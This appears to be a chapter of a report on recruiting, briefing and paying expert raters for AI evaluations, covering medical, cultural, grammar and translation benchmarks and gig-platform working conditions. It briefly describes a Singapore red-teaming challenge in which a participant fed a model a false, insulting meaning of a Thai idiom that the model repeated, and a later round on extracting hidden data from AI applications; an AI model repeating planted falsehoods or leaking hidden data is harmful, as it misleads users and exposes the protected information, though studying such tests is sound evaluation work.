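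Zheng and colleagues also had physicians grade answers from three models, DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and dropped the cases on which the answers met more than half of the criteria. Models therefore score low on ClinConsensus partly because of how the team chose the cases.

The main score has a threshold. An answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria earns nothing, and from there each further criterion earns an equal share of the credit. If s is the number of criteria met and k is the threshold, the credit for one answer is

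credit = max(0, s − k + 1) / (30 − k + 1)

With a threshold of 10, an answer that meets 14 criteria earns 5/21, or 24%. One that meets 9 earns nothing, and one that meets all 30 earns 100%. A model's score is its average credit over all the cases.

The threshold is meant to stop a model from earning a respectable average through scattered points, such as those for polite phrasing and standard disclaimers, while missing the substance of the case. But it can also favor an inconsistent model over a consistent one, which patients might not prefer. Suppose one model meets 9 criteria in every case, and another meets 18 in half of the cases and none in the rest. Both meet 30% of the criteria on average, but the first scores 0 and the second scores 21%.

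GPT-5.2 did best of the 11 models tested, meeting 52.1% of the criteria, with a threshold score of 32.9%. Grok 4.1 Fast came last, with 39.6% and 17.8%. Every model scored lower with the threshold than under a plain average, but their order was the same.

### Physicians' own answers

The threshold of 10 came from physicians' performance. Zheng and colleagues had physicians at leading hospitals answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians marked those answers. They met only 34% of the criteria, an average of 10.19 out of 30, which the team rounded to 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero.

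Models did better under the same kind of marking. When two groups of physicians marked the 11 models' answers to 250 cases, one group found that the answers met 51% of the criteria and the other 54%. The comparison is rough because the physicians had answered different cases, but it is fairer than comparing their 34% with the models' published scores. Those scores came from a stricter AI judge, which found that the answers to the same 250 cases met only 37% of the criteria.

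One explanation is that the criteria describe an ideal answer that few working doctors would write. Case writers had a day or more to list what a thorough answer could include, while a doctor answering the case might concentrate on what to do next and leave the rest for the consultation. Some criteria also suit a chatbot better than a doctor. Case writers could draw on a bank of 73 general criteria, such as reminding users not to share identifying details, stating that the advice does not replace a doctor's, and explaining public health insurance. Models met 60% of the general criteria that recur across cases but only 39% of those about the clinical content of a particular case.

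The physicians may also have left out things that patients needed to know. To find out, another panel could mark the missed criteria that would have changed a patient's care. Length is a less likely explanation for the differences between models, because longer answers scored only slightly higher. It could still explain the physicians' scores, because their answers may have been much shorter than any model's.

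Experts therefore do not necessarily meet the standard set by an expert-written rubric. Zheng and colleagues measured this gap by having other experts answer some of the tasks. Physicians scored 34%, and without that figure a reader could easily take a model's 52% for a failing grade. Zheng and colleagues call the threshold a reference point for coverage, not a safety standard. GDPval avoids this problem because its graders compare each model's work with something a professional produced.

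### Who counts as an expert

A licence is easy to verify, and in medicine and law it at least shows that a person has met the profession's minimum standard. But many of GDPval's occupations, such as concierge and film editor, generally have no licence. Requiring one also excludes doctors who trained abroad and have not requalified, and a licence does not cover the knowledge people have from growing up with a language or culture. A general medical licence also does not show that a physician knows a particular specialty, so in the largest part of ClinConsensus, physicians in the same specialty reviewed one another's cases.

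GDPval looked for seniority as well as experience. This probably brought in people who were used to judging others' work, but senior people may do less of the routine work themselves. A partner in an accounting firm, for example, may reconcile far fewer accounts than a junior accountant. Freelancers, people who took time out to raise children, and skilled practitioners who never wanted to manage anyone also find it harder to show a record of promotion and management.

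ClinConsensus offers some evidence that seniority makes little difference to how strictly doctors mark models' answers overall. Two groups marked the same 82,500 criteria. One group, with 80 residents (doctors still in training) and 10 more senior physicians, passed 51% of them. The other, with 45 physicians and no residents, passed 54%. The groups disagreed about many individual criteria, but physicians of equal rank might have disagreed just as often.

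Recruiters who use a work test rely less on a candidate's CV. The professional translators who marked English–Russian translations for Popov and colleagues had to pass an editing test, and OpenAI chose GDPval's reviewers by the quality of the tasks they had written. But busy professionals may refuse to take a test, especially an unpaid one. The test also has to involve the skill the job requires, because someone who writes excellent tasks may be a poor judge of other people's answers.

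Some recruiting firms now use an AI system to interview applicants, which lets them screen far more people than human interviewers could, and at any hour. AI interviews are likely to put off people who distrust the format and to disadvantage those who do their job well but describe it badly, particularly in a second language. An AI interviewer may also favour people whose reasoning and phrasing resemble its own, which would be a serious fault in a panel meant to judge AI.

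Forum AI, a company that evaluates models on politics and breaking news, relies on its raters' public reputations. According to its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, none of them are anonymous. The company argues that people who have spent decades building a name will resist pressure because they have more to lose. Raters need not be neutral, but they must be able to present opposing views fairly. The company also mixes types of expert. For an answer about a disputed military strike, it might combine a former policymaker who can read official signals, an investigative journalist who can tell first-hand reporting from repeated claims, and an academic who knows the history.

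The argument about reputation is plausible, but concern for reputation can also distort an expert's judgement. A well-known commentator has public positions to defend and may find it awkward to give a high mark to an answer that contradicts them. The method also misses specialists without a public profile, such as serving civil servants, younger researchers and people in countries where speaking openly about politics is dangerous. Forum AI sells evaluations by such panels, and its account includes no data showing that the panels judge better than anonymous experts would.

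Recruiting experts with different backgrounds may matter more than requiring any single credential. On a contested question, three people with the same career can easily overlook the same things, and a stricter entry requirement won't fix that.

### What a good briefing contains

Even well-chosen experts need to know what question they are answering. Neither GDPval nor ClinConsensus compared fully briefed experts with others, so most of the evidence for particular briefing steps comes from problems that those steps exposed or might have prevented.

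A briefing should start with the purpose of the ratings. GDPval's graders decided which piece of work was better, but a business might instead want to know whether it could use the model's version at all. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was in cases where it had lost to a human's. About half of the ratings called it acceptable but weaker than the human's, about 26% called it unfit for use, and 3% called it catastrophic. In the other 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better. Two models with the same win rate could differ a lot in how often they produce catastrophic work.

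To give these ratings, the experts needed severity anchors, or descriptions of each grade with examples. "Catastrophic" meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. "Bad" meant useless but not dangerous, such as irrelevant or incoherent text. Anchors matter most when severity affects a score. If the penalty is 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, an annotator who grades four errors as major deducts 20 points, while one who grades the same four as minor deducts 4.

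Worked examples show raters how to apply a criterion to a real output. In one ClinConsensus case, a patient with long-standing diabetes had worsening dizziness, a tight chest on exertion and a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude Opus 4.6 gave advice that was medically plausible but general. Two groups of physicians disagreed about whether it met criteria that called for specifics, such as when to seek emergency help or a warning that patients should not adjust medication on their own.

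Zheng and colleagues measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for criteria met and the F1 for criteria not met. Agreement between the groups was 0.25 on Claude's answer and 0.92 on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case. A score of 0.25 could result if one group passed all 30 criteria and the other passed only 10. The physicians may have agreed entirely about the medicine but interpreted the criteria differently. An example showing whether implied advice counts might have prevented much of the disagreement.

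Written guidance isn't always enough, as Donhauser and colleagues found when two students misread detailed instructions for labelling restaurant reviews. A pilot round catches such misreadings early and can also expose faults in the rating scheme. A pilot led to ClinConsensus's 30 criteria per case. With too few criteria, the physicians missed core parts of a case, and with too many they strayed into minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32. The physicians who wrote most of the cases also had training and their own pilot round before their work counted.

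After a pilot, raters should discuss the items they disagreed on. If they misunderstood a criterion, the organiser can rewrite it. If they hold different standards, the organiser has to choose one and put it in the guidelines, or report the disagreement with the results. Discussion is best kept to practice items, with the experts rating the real ones alone. When raters revise real scores after seeing one another's, as Fabbri and colleagues' experts did, some of the rise in agreement may come from better shared understanding and some from deference, and no one can tell from the scores how much comes from each.

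### Who should write the criteria

Experts don't have to write every criterion themselves. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI, compared criteria from experts, lay users and AI models. The experts were five dietitians and five maths teachers. The ten lay users had previously received help from a dietitian, tutor or teaching assistant. Each person wrote criteria for three requests in their field, first from the request alone and then after reading three AI answers to it. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same.

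The experts added professional knowledge that was not in the request. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. Lay users cared more about whether they could follow and use the answer. One wanted an answer about Crohn's disease to include a basic definition of the disease or its impact. The models mostly restated the request as a checklist. For the Crohn's question, one model's checklist included clear, actionable advice for a 25-year-old woman with the disease, which added little to the request.

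Reading the answers changed the experts' criteria. Before they saw any, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, and afterwards they wrote 4.2 each on average. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Earlier researchers had named this effect "criteria drift". It can improve a rubric. For example, one answer recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, which the models did not flag, and a dietitian added a rule against both.

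But drift can also tie the criteria too closely to the available answers. All three groups began to write criteria for features they had just seen, such as bullet points or a worked example. This is a particular risk with models, which tended to treat whatever an answer contained as something a good answer should have. After reading answers to an algebra problem, one model required a full breakdown of the next steps, while a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step so that the student could try the rest.

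Szymanski and colleagues recommend dividing the work into stages. Experts write detailed criteria before they see any answers, then return to review the answers if time and money allow. Lay users can give useful reactions to real answers, because their criteria concern how information is presented to them. Models can do basic checks of whether an answer follows the request, but the researchers advise against relying on models alone for tasks that need professional judgement.

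This seems a sensible way to use scarce expert time, but the researchers did not test whether writing a rubric in stages would make scores more accurate or change how systems rank. They also deliberately gave the models minimal instructions, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones might write more specific criteria. Experts can write criteria that are too precise. One dietitian wanted the answer about Crohn's disease to set a daily fluid target in ounces equal to half the person's weight in pounds. Another dietitian might use a different rule, and an answer that followed it would lose the mark, so a second expert in the same field should check such criteria before anyone uses them to mark answers.

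## How is judgement about language and culture obtained?

Doctors and lawyers are licensed by professional bodies, but no similar body exists for cultural knowledge. Some countries certify that translators and court interpreters can translate accurately, but no exam tests whether someone knows how to console a widow in Kannada or which jokes about a neighbouring province are friendly. People mostly learn such things by growing up somewhere, so an examining board would have to decide whose upbringing to use as the standard.

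Evaluators therefore have to work out for themselves whether they need a rater who is fluent in a language, knows a tradition, or belongs to the community that the output affects. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the government agency invited people to draw biased answers out of AI models. In an exchange in Thai, one participant gave a model a false and insulting meaning for the idiom "old chicken, mother snakehead fish", and the model repeated it. Thais often use the idiom for someone whom long experience has made clever or skilled. Any fluent Thai speaker could check the grammar of the model's answer, but only someone who knew the idiom could see that the meaning was wrong. An evaluator would have to ask older Thai women whether they would feel insulted.

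Questions about language and tradition require experts, while questions that depend on belonging to a community require a sample of its members. Two or three good experts may be enough, because they know more than most people and can be right when the majority is wrong. A community member needs no special knowledge to report her own reaction, but she cannot speak for her neighbours, so the evaluator needs many members, chosen to reflect the variety of the group. The sample must come from the affected group, because a random national sample of 100 people would include only about five members of a group that makes up 5% of the country.

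Many test questions need both language and cultural knowledge, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three native annotators recorded whether each of 500 questions in five languages required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, or no special knowledge. At least two of the three chose the same category on all but 23 questions.

### Indian experts and a filtered test

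OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test of how well AI models understand Indian culture and everyday life. The test has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, counting English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use in conversation. The questions cover ten fields, including food, law, religion and sport.

OpenAI worked with partners to find 261 experts across India who spoke both English and the relevant Indian language at a native level. They included a Telugu actor and screenwriter with more than 750 films, a Kannada dictionary editor, a chess grandmaster and a professor of architecture who studies the temples of Odisha. The announcement lists their achievements but doesn't mention an entry test or interview like those GDPval's experts had to pass.

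The experts wrote difficult questions about their own regions and specialties, an average of about nine each. For each question, they supplied an English translation, an ideal answer and a weighted rubric. An AI judge applies the rubric, as in PRBench. Other experts reviewed the drafts, and the question writers revised them until the reviewers approved.

These experts are good authorities on questions with a defensible answer, such as what a line of Malayalam verse alludes to. They don't represent Indians in general, and a film star may misjudge how an ordinary Telugu speaker would take a chatbot's joke. Most of the test doesn't require them to be representative, but the "Everyday Life" field is awkward because it is hard to say who counts as an expert in it.

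Before finalising the test, OpenAI tried the questions on its strongest models: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This left room for later models to improve but made comparison with other developers' models unfair.

Suppose a company builds a test of 1,000 questions, and its own model and a rival's each answer 700 correctly. Both models fail the same 200 questions, and each fails another 100 that the other gets right. If the company keeps only the 300 questions its own model failed, its model scores 0 and the rival's scores 100 out of 300, or 33%.

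IndQA's filter is milder, because it kept a question if most, rather than all, of the models tested failed it, but it biases scores in the same direction. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter could put all its models at a disadvantage against other companies'. It also warns against comparing scores across languages, since a model may score lower in Odia than in Tamil because the Odia questions are harder. The company plans to use IndQA mainly to track a single family of models over time. Even then, the filter probably exaggerates the first improvement, because the questions were selected for being hard for the older models, not for models released since.

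### Linguists and grammar

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of 30 languages, gives an idea of how large this kind of bias can be. The researchers work for TrainAI, part of the language-services company RWS. They had three professional linguists per language write sentences to fool AI models, half with a grammatical error and half without. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five chosen models misjudged it.

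M-GATE scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. A model that catches 34 of 50 errors and wrongly flags 16 of 50 correct sentences is right 68% of the time and scores 0.36. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had about that score overall. For each company with a model among the five used to select sentences, Burkert and colleagues re-scored all the models on the sentences that had qualified without that company's model. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the other companies' models, and those of DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07. Two newer xAI models had been at a disadvantage even though only an older one was among the five, so the effect can carry over to later versions. Google and OpenAI also had models among the five, but their models showed almost no effect.

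Three linguists can be enough for a grammar test, because its makers can restrict it to questions with a settled answer. Burkert and colleagues chose only languages with a widely accepted standard, settled spelling and an authority such as a language academy. They left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. Every error also had to be indisputable under the authority's rules. One Finnish example has "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the standard "Thaimaahan". The linguists looked for mistakes common among native speakers as well as learners, so ordinary speakers might well approve some of the wrong forms if the question were put to a vote.

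The other two linguists for the language then checked each sentence, and a single objection was enough to remove it. About 83% of the sentences passed. The reviewers knew the author's verdict and could see each other's, so this figure doesn't measure independent agreement. The check still mattered because linguists were paid only for sentences that fooled the models, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones.

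The study properly measures inter-rater agreement, but for a different task. A model translated English sentences into another language and back, and raters scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning was preserved. Three linguists, all native English speakers, independently rated 300 of these translations. Their alpha was 0.69. Any two of them gave the same score 51% of the time and came within one point of each other 79% of the time. Three AI judges agreed with each other more closely, with an alpha of 0.82, and their average score correlated with the linguists' average at 0.78.

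These are respectable results for comparing two English texts. But the linguists never saw the Khmer or Tigrinya in between, so the figures are no evidence that experts agree about those languages. Round-trip translation can also mislead, as Burkert and colleagues accept, because a poor translation can come back as the right English and a good one can be mistranslated on the way back.

### Experts who speak for a country

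Singapore's exercise used experts both for their knowledge and as representatives of their countries. In November 2024, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies took part, about six from each of nine Asian countries. Beforehand, they gave examples of local prejudices and voted on which kinds of bias mattered most in their countries. India's group added caste to the organisers' list and South Korea's added physical appearance. Vietnam's group pointed out that age prejudice in their country tends to target young people.

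The experts were well placed to supply these things, which outsiders might easily have missed. But half a dozen specialists can't determine by vote which prejudice worries Indonesians most, because that depends on what Indonesians in general think. IMDA itself notes that such small groups may not reflect the diversity within each country.

The participants then put everyday requests to the models in English and in a regional language, and flagged answers they considered biased. Annotators decided which flags to accept:

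| | Flagged | Accepted | Rejected | Disputed | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 408 | 13 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 449 | 4 | 67.2% |

IMDA takes the gap as a sign that models' safeguards are weaker outside English, though it warns that the participants' own language skills influenced the numbers. But the annotators also differed, since staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers and one annotator from each country scored the regional ones. The same gap would appear if the local annotators were more likely to recognise an insult. Having the same bilingual people score both sets would have helped to separate the two explanations.

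Each country had only one annotator, so inter-rater agreement also cannot be calculated. The rejected flags are only a rough substitute, because participants earned points for each accepted example and so had a reason to flag doubtful ones.

Some cases were hard for anyone to judge. A model asked to help a man from the Indian state of Bihar find a partner suggested cities in Bihar, and a participant flagged this as regional bias. IMDA thinks the penalty may have been unfair, since many Indians look for a partner from their own region. The annotators had half a day's training, including borderline examples, but still struggled to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". Some would have preferred a sliding scale. The next edition avoided this difficulty by setting a different task. For IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries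 tried to extract hidden data from AI applications, and anyone could check whether they had succeeded.

### Disagreement within a culture

More annotators would have made Singapore's results more reliable, but they would also have disagreed with one another. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers from each country rated how culturally sensitive each test item was on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement was moderate at best, with an average weighted kappa of 0.50.

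Disagreement among raters from one country is probably partly noise, but customs also differ within a country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) put 611 questions about everyday life to five people from each of five regions of India. A region got a reference answer when at least four of its five people agreed. For the most common gift to new parents, the answer was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, clothes in the east and west, and jewellery and sweets in the centre.

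Only 132 of the 611 questions had a reference answer from all five regions, and the answers matched on 52 of those, or 39.4%. The paper's abstract gives that percentage as if it applied to every question, but the regions shared an answer on about 9% of the full set. The matching rule was strict, though, and may make India look more divided than it is. It counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about cloth for celebrations.

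Five people are also too few to speak for a region. Suppose 70% of its inhabitants follow a custom and the rest do various other things. The chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people will name that custom is

5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.53

A custom that 70% of a region follows would fail to become the region's reference answer almost half the time. With 100 people, the evaluator could estimate that share to within about nine points either way. The results are good evidence that one Indian's answers don't represent all of India, but much weaker evidence of how far any two regions differ.

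Test makers disagree about how to handle such differences. Many want a single reference answer for each item, because it simplifies scoring and prevents careless votes from being mistaken for cultural differences. They usually discard the items on which raters disagree. The test then covers only the parts of a culture that raters agree on, which may be where models need the least help.

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 tests of cultural knowledge, values and bias. They objected to the habit of treating a country as one culture and an individual annotator as its representative. They point out that anthropologists study culture as something people argue over and change. They want test makers to record disagreements as data and accept more than one answer as correct.

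Humanities scholars Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Computational hermeneutics*, arguing that many cultural tasks have no single correct answer. Meaning depends on who is reading and when, so a reader today understands *Huckleberry Finn* differently from an American of the 1880s. Critics can make a good case either that Andy Warhol's soup cans mocked consumerism or that they celebrated it. A rater who marks one reading as correct is mostly recording her own assumptions. Ambiguity may even be the point, since a poem usually loses something if it can be read only one way.

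Kommers and colleagues can still hold that some answers are better than others. They draw on hermeneutics, a tradition largely about how to tell a good interpretation from a bad one. They also accept standard tests for tasks with a well-defined answer. For cultural work, they would ask whether a response is appropriate in a particular setting and judge it over several exchanges with the people involved.

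The practical reply is that a developer has to decide which version of a model to release and whether the model will tell a joke or decline to, and well-argued interpretations don't settle either question.

Developers can still reach a decision when they keep the full spread of answers, and it may be a better one. Suppose ten members of a community read two possible replies to a message about a death. Six find the first reply respectful and four find it cold, while all ten find the second respectful. A majority vote labels both replies "respectful", so the developer has no reason to prefer either. The full count shows that the second is safer. The four who objected may also all belong to the same religious minority, which a single label would hide. The developer still has to decide how many objections are too many, because a rating procedure can't settle that.

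*ScopeBench* (2026) offers a compromise between publishing a single answer and publishing every vote. Its annotators voted on whether social norms were universal or specific to a culture, with three votes per norm. The dataset includes the majority label for users who need one answer, along with the individual votes and a "soft" label based on their proportions, so that a two-to-one split counts as about 0.67. Of the 3,323 norms in the dataset, 97.44% had unanimous votes, but the dataset excludes norms on which fewer than two of three annotators supported the original label. Publishing the excluded norms would make the record more useful, since people disagreed most about them.

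A single reference answer suits questions that a language or tradition has settled, such as the correct ending of a Finnish word or the meaning of a Thai idiom. Questions about people's reactions need the full distribution of responses, because a single label discards most of the information. Questions of interpretation fall somewhere in between. Two professors of Bengali literature can read a poem differently and both be right, so a rubric for such questions should accept any well-supported reading.

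### Small languages

All these methods depend on the evaluator having raters to choose from. Oshiwambo is a group of closely related languages with over a million speakers in northern Namibia and southern Angola. Google Translate and DeepL don't offer it. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a plan to test how well AI systems translate between English and Oshiwambo's two standard written forms, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama.

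Two paid translators in Namibia are to produce reference translations of 600 English sentences. Both will independently translate the same 30 of these sentences, and the project will publish the two versions side by side without declaring either correct. For the ratings, Küpers prefers many native speakers to one or two academics. Five to ten speakers of each written form would rate translations of 50 sentences from 1 to 5, once for accuracy and once for how naturally they read. The raters would see only "Translation A" and "Translation B", in random order. Each session would include five to ten of what Küpers calls "calibration items", which would help the organisers identify and exclude unreliable raters.

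This is only a design so far, and the ratings are due in the first quarter of 2027. Ordinary speakers are a sensible choice for judging whether a translation reads naturally, because they are the people who would use it. Accuracy is harder for them to judge, since professional translators find more of the serious errors than other fluent speakers do.

The volunteers would come from about 40 Oshiwambo speakers who already support Ongiini, the project behind the test, which runs an AI assistant on WhatsApp. Küpers acknowledges that this is selection bias. Blinding should stop the volunteers from favouring a system by name, but it can't make enthusiasts as critical as sceptics. If they are lenient towards machine translation in general, every system's score will be too high, though the ranking may not change.

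The plan may also give academics more power than intended. When ratings of a translation differ by two points or more, an outside academic would adjudicate. In the M-GATE study, professional linguists differed by that much in about 21% of pairs of ratings. Five raters make ten pairs, so at that rate about two pairs per translation would trigger the rule on average, and the academic would make the final decision on many translations. M-GATE's sample deliberately included many middling translations, so the rate under the plan could be lower. Publishing the speakers' ratings from before adjudication would avoid the problem.

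The fewer speakers a language has, the more likely its qualified raters are to know one another. Burkert and colleagues included Dzongkha, with about 170,000 speakers, and Fijian, with about 350,000. Their reviewers saw pseudonyms instead of authors' names, but a pseudonym may do little to hide an author's identity if only three linguists work on a language and they know each other's writing.

Some of the people best able to judge a system may also have built it. Küpers knows of only one translation system made specifically for Oshiwambo, Meyabase, and hopes its makers will enter it. Teams that submit a system before the deadline will receive an offer to co-author the eventual paper, so developers could help write the evaluation of their own systems. Barring everyone with a connection to a system might leave no raters, especially where no company or government has paid to train more people.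 Raters can at least declare their links to the systems and to each other, and avoid rating the output of any system they helped build. Küpers plans to publish every system's translations, which would let other speakers challenge the ratings.

Speakers who live abroad could add some independence, although their sense of what sounds natural may be out of date. Round-trip translation needs no speakers, and the models' average score on it was 0.88 out of 1 for German but only 0.29 for Fijian. That low score is enough to show that the models do badly, but a translation that comes back as good English could still read strangely in Fijian, which only a Fijian reader would notice.

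## What are expert raters paid, and what does an evaluation cost?

In late 2026, platforms that recruit doctors, lawyers and accountants for AI companies typically advertise between about $20 and $300 an hour, and advertised pay for similar work can differ by a factor of ten. At $50 to $150 an hour, having experts grade one model on GDPval's 220 tasks the way OpenAI did would cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000.

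Most published rates are for "AI training", a label recruiters use for both grading outputs and writing examples that models learn from, so these rates are a reasonable guide to what raters are paid.

### Advertised rates

In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board compares the hourly rates on the platforms' public listings. On 4 December 2026 there were 3,988 open roles with a stated rate. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median rate ran from $24 at a platform called Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. When the site included roles in all countries, the lowest median fell to $12, at Welo Data. Single fields show similar gaps:

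| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

These figures appear to include roles outside the US, so part of each gap may reflect where a platform hires.

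The $300 median is hard to reconcile with the table, where no platform's median is above $180 in any of the three fields. It probably comes from a few highly paid roles in law or medicine, too few for the site to include Surge AI in the comparison for those fields. A budget based on $300 an hour would be too high for most panels.

For English, the language most often listed, platform medians range from $12 at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr. That range has little to do with English itself, because an English-language role may require a surgeon or only a careful reader. Some language work is also priced per item. Popov and colleagues' estimate for having one professional mark 10,000 English–Russian translations works out to about $4.90 per translation.

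Individual listings can pay more than any of the medians. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports October offers of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) puts the going rate for specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more.

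Crowd work is far cheaper. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that look up documents before composing an answer. The researchers paid crowd workers the equivalent of $14.40 an hour to write such answers and $13.20 an hour to compare them. Workers received $5.50 for comparing 15 pairs of answers, which took 25 minutes on average, or about 100 seconds a pair.

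Each worker's judgment of one pair therefore costs 37 cents. An expert paid $100 an hour who spends an hour on a GDPval comparison costs about 270 times as much. The expert's hourly rate is less than eight times the crowd worker's, and the rest of the difference comes from the longer time the expert spends on each comparison. Evaluators may therefore save more by using shorter tasks than by hiring cheaper experts, provided the short tasks still test what matters.

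### Advertised rates are not earnings

An hourly rate doesn't show how many hours a rater will get. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, pays its contractors more than $2 million a day. Mercor has said that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If both figures describe the same period, the average contractor earns between $330 and $470 a week, or three to five hours' pay at $100 an hour. The range depends on whether Mercor pays out five or seven days a week.

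Earnings vary widely around the average. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge, and the passage that Longreads quotes from it mentions a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Others he met waited weeks for a project to start.

Job boards also have a reason to make the work look attractive, since they depend on visitors. Mercor pays several hundred dollars for a successful referral, and some people have promoted the company so persistently that several Reddit forums banned any mention of it.

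### How the intermediaries work

Many AI developers buy expert work from an intermediary such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI or Turing. The developer contracts with the intermediary, which hires the professionals, usually as independent contractors. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) likens the companies' pitch to an Uber for AI-training talent. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that investors have valued Surge AI at $25 billion, Mercor, founded in 2023, at $10 billion, and Turing at $2.2 billion.

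Demand for expert work comes in bursts. Dzieza describes a cycle in which a developer finds that its model is weak at, say, chemistry and orders a batch of work from chemists. The project then stops while the developer tests whether the batch helped. The developer may then order something slightly different, switch suppliers or stop buying. Demand for evaluation is likely to be just as irregular, because a developer needs most of its ratings when it has a new model to test.

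The intermediary keeps the difference between what the client pays and what the raters earn, so it earns less if tasks take longer than it expected. Suppose it charges $300 per graded output and expects each to take two hours at $100 an hour, which leaves it $100. If the client adds requirements and each output takes three hours, the intermediary keeps nothing. It can try to renegotiate with the client, which has other suppliers, or it can cut the raters' pay or the time it allows them. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that demands had grown and pay had fallen as projects went on.

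The intermediary bears the cost of a slow task under hourly pay, but the rater bears it under a flat fee. The crowd workers who compared answers for Gienapp and colleagues received a flat fee that worked out to $13.20 an hour if they took the average 25 minutes. Those who finished in ten minutes, the fastest time the researchers accepted, made $33 an hour, while those who took 40 minutes made $8.25. A flat fee therefore rewards speed, which is a poor incentive when the evaluator wants people to read closely.

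Some companies advertise an hourly rate but limit the paid time per task. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), former worker Steve McKinney alleged that Scale AI promised $25 to $40 an hour on its Outlier platform, then reduced or refused payment when work ran over the limit. With a one-hour limit at $40, a rater who needs 90 minutes earns about $27 an hour.

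Raters may also have to qualify before they earn anything. Applicants to Mercor start with a video interview conducted by an AI system, and one writer told Dzieza that she had applied for dozens of the company's projects and got three. In *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, Dzieza reports that workers suing Surge AI complain of extensive unpaid training and testing before projects. A rater who spent three unpaid hours qualifying for ten hours of work at $50 an hour would really earn about $38 an hour. Gienapp and colleagues, by contrast, paid applicants for their trial answers.

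### Working conditions

Dzieza's feature is mostly about people who produce training data, but the same companies also employ people to evaluate AI systems, and one woman he interviewed had done both. Her first project at Mercor stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Mercor then offered her a job judging conversations between chatbots and their users. The offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later.

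Mercor requires its contractors to install software that records their working time. Dzieza's interviewees said the software could deduct minutes it classed as unproductive, and that people who went over the target time sometimes disappeared from the project. In response, a television producer switched the software off while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran long. According to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), Mercor says the software confirms that contractors are working during the hours they bill and are not using AI to do the job for them.

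This unpaid work also distorts research. If raters hide the time they spend, an evaluator who reads the software's records will underestimate how long the task takes and set the next budget and time limit too low.

The workers generally don't know whose model they are working on. Managers call the customer "the client", projects have code names, and contracts forbid workers who learn the customer's name from telling even colleagues. This secrecy has an advantage for evaluation, since raters who don't know the developer can't favour it. But they also can't declare that they own its shares or are applying for a job there. And raters who don't know what their ratings are for have to guess which faults matter.

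Pay cuts can be abrupt. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which thousands of people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16, which was below the minimum wage in California, where some of them lived. The work was not specialized, though at least one worker was an experienced graphic designer.

Mercor's spokeswoman, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work "can extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She attributed many of the complaints to people expecting something like a full-time job. A worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform told AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, that Outlier suspended their account over an alleged policy breach and never paid the $20 to $30 they had already earned. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* adds that Outlier replied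 to the group's questions about wage theft but did not answer the specific ones.

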